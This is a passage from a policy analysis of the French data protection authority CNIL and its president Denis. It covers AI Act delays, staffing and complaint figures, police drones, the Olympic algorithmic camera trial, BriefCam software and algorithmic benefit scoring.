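Most of the high-risk duties were not due to apply until 2 August 2026, and the EU then postponed them. As The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to areas such as hiring, education and policing, and the later one to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

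France's delay was part of a wider problem that led to this decision. In its proposal, which the Sénat has published, the European Commission listed among the difficulties the late designation of national authorities and a lack of technical standards for high-risk systems. A Sénat report of May 2026 emphasized the standards, which companies need in order to know how to comply. In the amendment, the Council of the EU (2026) and the European Parliament also called on authorities to avoid overlapping supervision, a particular risk in a system with seventeen authorities.

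The amendment gives the CNIL sixteen more months to prepare for most of its new work. Denis, whose term ends in early 2029, will therefore oversee the high-risk rules for little more than a year.

### Staff and complaints

Denis gave two starting figures for the growth in the CNIL's staff. In writing, she said it had grown from 200 full-time equivalents when she arrived to 288 on 1 January 2024. At the hearing, two days after she gave those written figures, she said it had risen from 215. Both starting figures match the CNIL's annual series, which lists 200 staff in 2018 and 215 in 2019, the year she took office. The increase was therefore 44 or 34 per cent, depending on the starting year.

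She also told the deputies that her British and German counterparts each had more than 1,000 staff. These figures are not directly comparable. Germany passes 1,000 only when the staff of its federal data protection commissioner and the separate authorities in its sixteen states are combined. The British office also enforces freedom of information law, which another commission handles in France. But population explains little of the gap, since 1,000 staff for Germany's 84 million people is about 12 per million, while the CNIL had about 4 per million.

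Complaints give another measure of the pressure on the CNIL. The figures below come from Denis's written answers and the annual report.

| | 2018 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Staff (full-time equivalents) | 200 | 288 | 303 |
| Complaints received | 11,077 | 16,109 | 20,150 |
| Complaints per staff member | 55.4 | 55.9 | 66.5 |

Recruitment kept pace with complaints until 2023. In 2022 and 2023 the CNIL dealt with more complaints than it received, for the first time in over ten years. When Denis asked for more resources in January 2024, she based her case mainly on future work. Over the next two years complaints per staff member rose by 19 per cent, and in 2025 the CNIL received about 2,000 more complaints than it handled.

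The ratio is a rough guide, since only about 13 per cent of the staff work in the department for complaints and individual rights. It also leaves out requests from people who wanted the CNIL to check files on their behalf, which fell from 24,176 in 2023 to 6,999 in 2025. The great majority of the 2023 requests were about the national register of bank accounts, and those requests no longer go through the CNIL. Over the same period, reports of data breaches, which can take far more work, rose from 4,668 to 6,167.

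At the 2024 hearing, Philippe Gosselin asked Denis what level of resources would be ideal. She replied that the CNIL had received good support from the state but needed more money to recruit engineers, computer scientists and lawyers in a competitive market. She did not give a total, and her only estimate was that a planned filter against fraudulent websites would take five to ten full-time posts.

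Her tone had changed by December 2025, when she told the deputies that the CNIL's duties had grown at an unprecedented rate in two years while its budget had stayed stable. She feared it could not fully meet expectations without more resources. She overstated the growth in complaints, saying they had risen by 28 per cent in 2025, from nearly 18,000 the year before. The final total implies a rise of about an eighth.

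The annual report of May 2026 supports her on the main point. A provisional five-year budget had allowed for ten new posts in 2025, but the CNIL got six, none of them in the AI department. For 2026, when the CNIL expected to receive its AI Act powers, the government gave it no new posts. Its 2025 budget was €30.2 million, of which €26 million was for salaries. After unavoidable running costs, about €500,000 remained for new projects. But the CNIL spent only 97 per cent of its salary budget, partly because vacancies took time to fill, so extra posts would not have produced extra staff immediately.

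The AI department had five people when the CNIL created it in 2023 and six in the spring of 2026. Denis wrote that it would have to grow. Other departments will share the work and ANSSI and PEReN may help with testing, but six specialists are very few for a remit that ranges from school software to border control. The postponement gives the CNIL one full budget year, 2027, to recruit more before most of the high-risk duties begin that December.

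## Camera surveillance and government algorithms

In January 2024 the CNIL had no AI Act powers over police or biometric systems, so Denis answered the deputies' questions about surveillance based on existing law. Her answers followed the rule that Parliament decides whether the authorities may use an intrusive technology, and the CNIL checks that each use has a legal basis and respects the safeguards.

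The rule rests on Article 34 of the Constitution, under which statute sets the fundamental guarantees for public liberties. Cameras that analyse a crowd can affect people's freedom to protest or worship. In her written answers, Denis therefore called for democratic debate, particularly in Parliament, to set the limits on such cameras. The drawback is that when Parliament wants to permit something, the CNIL can only advise.

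### Drones

During the Covid lockdown of spring 2020, police and gendarmes flew camera drones to look for people breaking the rules. Denis wrote to the interior ministry on 23 April to ask about the data. It did not reply, and she opened an inspection on 7 May (CNIL, 2021). The Conseil d'État ruled against police drones for lack of a legal basis. In January 2021 the CNIL's restricted committee, to which Denis had referred the case, ordered the ministry to stop using the drones until a law allowed it.

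Parliament passed that law in January 2022, and a decree put it into effect in April 2023. Denis described its safeguards to the deputies. A prefect, the state's representative in each department, must authorise the flights in an order that people can challenge in court. Each department has a quota of drones. The police may fly them only for listed purposes and must inform the public where possible. The CNIL checks, for example, whether the drones film inside buildings.

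The CNIL kept police drones grounded for more than two years and helped bring about rules for them, but it did not prevent their return. Emmanuelle Ménard, an independent deputy, asked whether the CNIL would change its position so that firefighters and municipal police could use drones to check for ambushes. Denis replied that this was for Parliament to decide.

### The Olympic camera trial

Parliament legislated first on algorithmic video surveillance. A law of 19 May 2023 on the Paris Olympics let the authorities test software that analyses images from street cameras and drones in real time. They could use it until 31 March 2025 at sporting, recreational and cultural events particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence. A decree limited the software to detecting eight kinds of incident, including abandoned objects, weapons, fires, falls, crowd surges and vehicles going the wrong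 way.

The law ruled out facial recognition, sound recording and automated decisions, so an alert could only prompt an officer to look at the screen. It also required an evaluation. The Conseil constitutionnel, the court that reviews French statutes, upheld the scheme with reservations in *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023). One reservation was that a prefect must withdraw an authorisation as soon as the reasons for it no longer apply.

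Parliament had also asked the CNIL to advise the software's suppliers. Denis told the deputies that it had worked with about ten of them for several months and had paid particular attention to bias. She promised to watch how the authorities used the cameras and how they collected data from people entering the secure zones around Olympic sites. Residents and visitors would need a QR code to enter some of these zones, and the CNIL wanted them to be able to get permission without going online.

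Jordan Guitton asked what she thought of a trial that would continue for six months after the Games. She did not answer that question.

### Four uses of camera software

Sandra Regol, a Green deputy, raised the court cases over towns' use of video software. Replying to Regol and others, Denis distinguished four uses, each with its own rule. The table lists the rules as they stood in 2024, based on the hearing and the CNIL's *Utilisation de BriefCam et d'autres logiciels d'analyse vidéo par l'État* (2024).

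| Use | Rule |
|---|---|
| Detecting events or behaviour in real time | Forbidden in public places outside the Olympic trial |
| Producing statistics, for example on traffic | Allowed if the public is properly informed |
| Reading number plates | Towns may check paid parking, but may not use the readers to record offences |
| Searching recorded footage | Allowed in criminal investigations, under a magistrate's control |

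The number-plate rule caused the sharpest exchange of the hearing. Denis had sent formal notices to 38 towns that used number-plate readers to record offences. Yoann Gillet, of the Rassemblement national, objected that the CNIL had also targeted towns that merely stored plate numbers in case investigators asked for them. He argued that towns install the equipment and have agreements with the national police. Denis answered that under such agreements, the police or gendarmerie must operate the system, and the town may not look at the images. The interior ministry agreed with this interpretation and had supplied the list of 38 towns. She added that she could have gone much further than sending formal notices, and that she had not published them.

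Éric Pauget, a conservative deputy, returned to the subject in December 2025, complaining that the state encouraged and helped towns to buy plate readers that the CNIL then stopped them from using. Denis repeated that towns could pay for readers for the national police but could not have the data. By her own rule, only Parliament could change this, and it was already considering wider access for other services. In July 2026, Intelligence Online's *La loi RIPOST ouvre un accès à la surveillance des véhicules* reported that the interior ministry had used the RIPOST security bill to extend access to plate data, including for the intelligence services.

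### Searches of recorded footage

Denis told the deputies that in the coming months the CNIL would look at software that searches recordings for a person's characteristics or a type of behaviour. It had already sent its first questions to the interior ministry on 6 December 2023, after the investigative outlet Disclose reported on 14 November that the police were secretly using such software, made by BriefCam and capable of facial recognition.

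The CNIL published the results a year later. The ministry's services were not analysing street images in real time, but some had been searching recordings with this kind of software since 2015. An investigator can use it to find a red car or a person matching a description in hours of footage. The law permits this if a magistrate authorises it and the service has first sent the CNIL a declaration and a risk assessment. The national police sent their declaration in December 2023, eight years late, according to the CNIL's *Décision n° MED-2024-150 du 15 novembre 2024* (2024). The CNIL also considered it probable that they had not always obtained a magistrate's permission, because the ministry did not think at the time that these rules applied.

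BriefCam added facial recognition in an update that the ministry had not asked for. The gendarmerie admitted using it once, during the riots of summer 2023, and the CNIL ruled that this was illegal. The gendarmerie's own word is weak evidence that it used the feature only once. The gendarmerie unit had uninstalled the equipment by the time inspectors arrived in May 2024, leaving them nothing to examine. Denis ordered the ministry to send the missing documents and to remove or disable the facial recognition.

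The CNIL also inspected eight towns and sent formal notices to six. It found no facial recognition, but some towns were using software to detect illegal parking, gatherings or other "abnormal" events in real time, which the law forbids. Others produced lawful statistics without telling the public enough about them. Searching recordings at investigators' request was legal, but municipal police could not start such searches themselves.

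### How well the cameras worked

An independent committee, including two members chosen by the CNIL, evaluated the Olympic trial. Julien Rancoule, of the Rassemblement national, summarised its report at the December 2025 hearing, saying that technical performance was uneven and the number of false alerts was sometimes high. The committee found no breach of the law or the Constitution. Molac and Huwart (2025), who oppose the cameras, called the results very mixed in *Amendement n° CL22*.

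Denis told the deputies that the "false positive" rate for weapons and falls was between 50 and 70 per cent, according to the Assemblée nationale record. She presumably meant the share of alerts that were wrong, since software that raised an alarm at half of all ordinary scenes would be unusable. If so, at the 70 per cent rate an officer would have to check ten alerts to find three real events. The figure does not show how many weapons or falls the software missed. The software was more reliable at spotting people in forbidden areas and vehicles going the wrong way, which are easier to define. Denis added that the large police presence at the Games might have made the cameras seem less useful than they would be elsewhere.

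Denis did not think algorithmic video surveillance was harmless, even without facial recognition. The number of officers watching the screens limits ordinary video surveillance, and software removes that limit. She said this difference of degree was almost a difference in kind. She was more worried about identifying individuals than about measuring crowd density, and warned against expecting the cameras to solve the problems they detect.

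Élisa Martin, of La France insoumise, asked whether the CNIL had received the quarterly reports it was due. Denis thought it had received some, but could not say how many and promised a written answer. This was a poor reply, since the reports were one of the trial's safeguards. She also accepted that notices to the public had not always been visible or easy to understand. The CNIL had received about twenty complaints. It had carried out about ten inspections during the Games and more afterwards, and had found no breach. The inspections during the Games also covered the QR codes, so fewer than ten may have concerned the cameras.

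### The attempts to extend the trial

Parliament first tried to extend the trial through a law on transport security. The Conseil constitutionnel struck out that provision on 24 April 2025 because it had no link, even indirect, to the original bill. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025) noted this ruling in a submission to the court on another law. The court's objection was procedural, so the government could try again.

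A bill on the 2030 Winter Olympics revived the trial until the end of 2027, so the extension would expire more than two years before the Games. According to the Assemblée nationale, one supporter argued in committee that the first trial had been too short to show what the technology could do, but that an experiment should not go on for ever. Molac and Huwart proposed deleting the article, partly because they feared it would lead to facial recognition, but the committee rejected their amendment.

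The extension became law. By July 2026, some deputies wanted to move its end date from 2027 to 2030, according to an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale. Parliament adopted the RIPOST law the same month, and the Conseil constitutionnel upheld most of it on 14 August, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) lists algorithmic video surveillance first among the adopted measures.

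Denis told the deputies in December 2025 that the CNIL would examine whether any general use of the software in towns' camera control rooms was necessary and proportionate. She had named the scheme's experimental status as one of its safeguards, but each extension makes it harder to call the scheme an experiment.

### Advising suppliers and inspecting their systems

The CNIL advised the suppliers of the Olympic software and later inspected its use. A regulator may be reluctant to find fault with a system it helped to shape, and a supplier can defend itself by saying that it followed the regulator's advice. The national human rights commission (CNCDH) warned in its *Avis sur la surveillance de l'espace public* (2024) that suppliers largely determine what counts as abnormal behaviour, because they usually select the images from which the software learns. An opponent of the extension told the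 Assembly that public authorities had no real control over these algorithms, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mercredi 17 décembre 2025* (2025).

Denis considers advice and enforcement to be two stages of the same job. Her model was the CNIL's work on advertising cookies, in which it discussed the rules with companies, helped them comply, then inspected them and penalised those that still did not comply. For the cameras, she could also point out that Parliament had asked for the advice.

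The comparison with cookies is reassuring up to a point, since the CNIL later imposed large fines in that area. Its camera inspections also covered the interior ministry and transport operators, while its advice had gone to suppliers. But they were using the suppliers' software, so the CNIL was still partly judging the results of its own advice. The evaluation committee was a more independent check, although the CNIL chose two of its members.

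### Benefit scores and university admissions

Hervé Saulignac, a Socialist deputy, asked Denis about the algorithm that the family benefits agency, the Cnaf, uses to decide whom to check for errors and fraud. He said it gave each claimant a suspicion score based on factors such as low income, unemployment, disability and being a single mother. Davy Rimane, a deputy from French Guiana, asked what the CNIL was doing about racial discrimination by algorithms more generally.

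Denis replied that the CNIL was inspecting the Cnaf and several local benefit offices, and had contacted the Défenseure des droits about discrimination. She said the algorithms under inspection were much more recent than those in the press, and she hoped they would not have the same faults. She could say no more while the inspection was under way. In October 2024 La Quadrature du Net and fourteen other organisations challenged the scoring before the Conseil d'État. When a deputy asked her about benefit fraud in December 2025, Denis did not mention the inspection's outcome. She said her main concern was to avoid purely automated decisions, and cited the Dutch scandal in which biased algorithms had led to false accusations of fraud.

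This principle does not fully answer Saulignac's objection. A benefits officer can make every final decision while the score determines who is inspected. Suppose there are 100,000 single mothers and 100,000 other claimants, and 5 per cent of each group are overpaid. If inspectors use the score and visit 10 per cent of the single mothers but 2 per cent of the others, they will find 500 overpayments in the first group and 100 in the second. Single mothers will seem five times as likely to be overpaid, although the true rates are equal. The agency could keep this distortion out of the algorithm by training it on random checks, but the single mothers would still face five times as many inspections.

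The legal rule on automated decisions may apply even when a human signs the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa, that a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation receiving it relies on it heavily. The rule covers only decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, so it is debatable whether selecting someone for an inspection would qualify.

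Denis cited APB, the national system that once allocated university places, as evidence that the CNIL could change a public algorithm. She said that a CNIL formal notice, along with anger at APB's use of lotteries, had led the government to replace the system with Parcoursup, which was meant to be more transparent and to avoid fully automated decisions. The CNIL issued the notice in 2017, before Denis joined.

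The example is awkward because Saulignac and Rimane had both just named Parcoursup as a source of discrimination. Under Parcoursup, university committees examine the applications, but they can first sort them with their own algorithms. The Conseil constitutionnel ruled in 2020 that universities must publish their criteria after each admissions round and say how far they used algorithms. Replacing APB brought people back into the procedure, but it also spread the automated sorting across many institutions, where it is harder to inspect.

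### The CNIL's limits against the state

The CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2024* (2025) dates the state's exemption from CNIL fines to 2004, when Parliament introduced the fines. After the reprimand over the pension reform video, Paul Molac asked Denis whether she needed stronger sanctions against government departments. She replied that the bad publicity had been a real punishment and did not ask for the power to fine them. She gave examples of what the CNIL could achieve without that power, including a case against the economy ministry. According to the Assemblée nationale, the CNIL had sanctioned the ministry over a customs file on ships and their crews that had no legal basis, and the government had then submitted a new text.

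A fine on a ministry would mostly transfer money within the state, and an order to stop, as with the drones, can achieve more. The greater weakness is that the CNIL can't act against a ministry's practices unless it knows about them. The police used video analysis software for eight years without declaring it, and the CNIL acted after journalists exposed it.

Denis was more openly dissatisfied that the government had not consulted the CNIL on the remote activation of phones in criminal investigations, a practice she called particularly intrusive. The original bill would have let investigators secretly use a suspect's phone as a microphone or camera, or to locate the suspect. In November 2023 the Conseil constitutionnel struck out the provisions on sound and images but allowed location tracking. Denis suggested that a future law could widen the duty to consult the CNIL, which would let it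 warn Parliament about such a measure before the vote, although Parliament could still ignore the warning.
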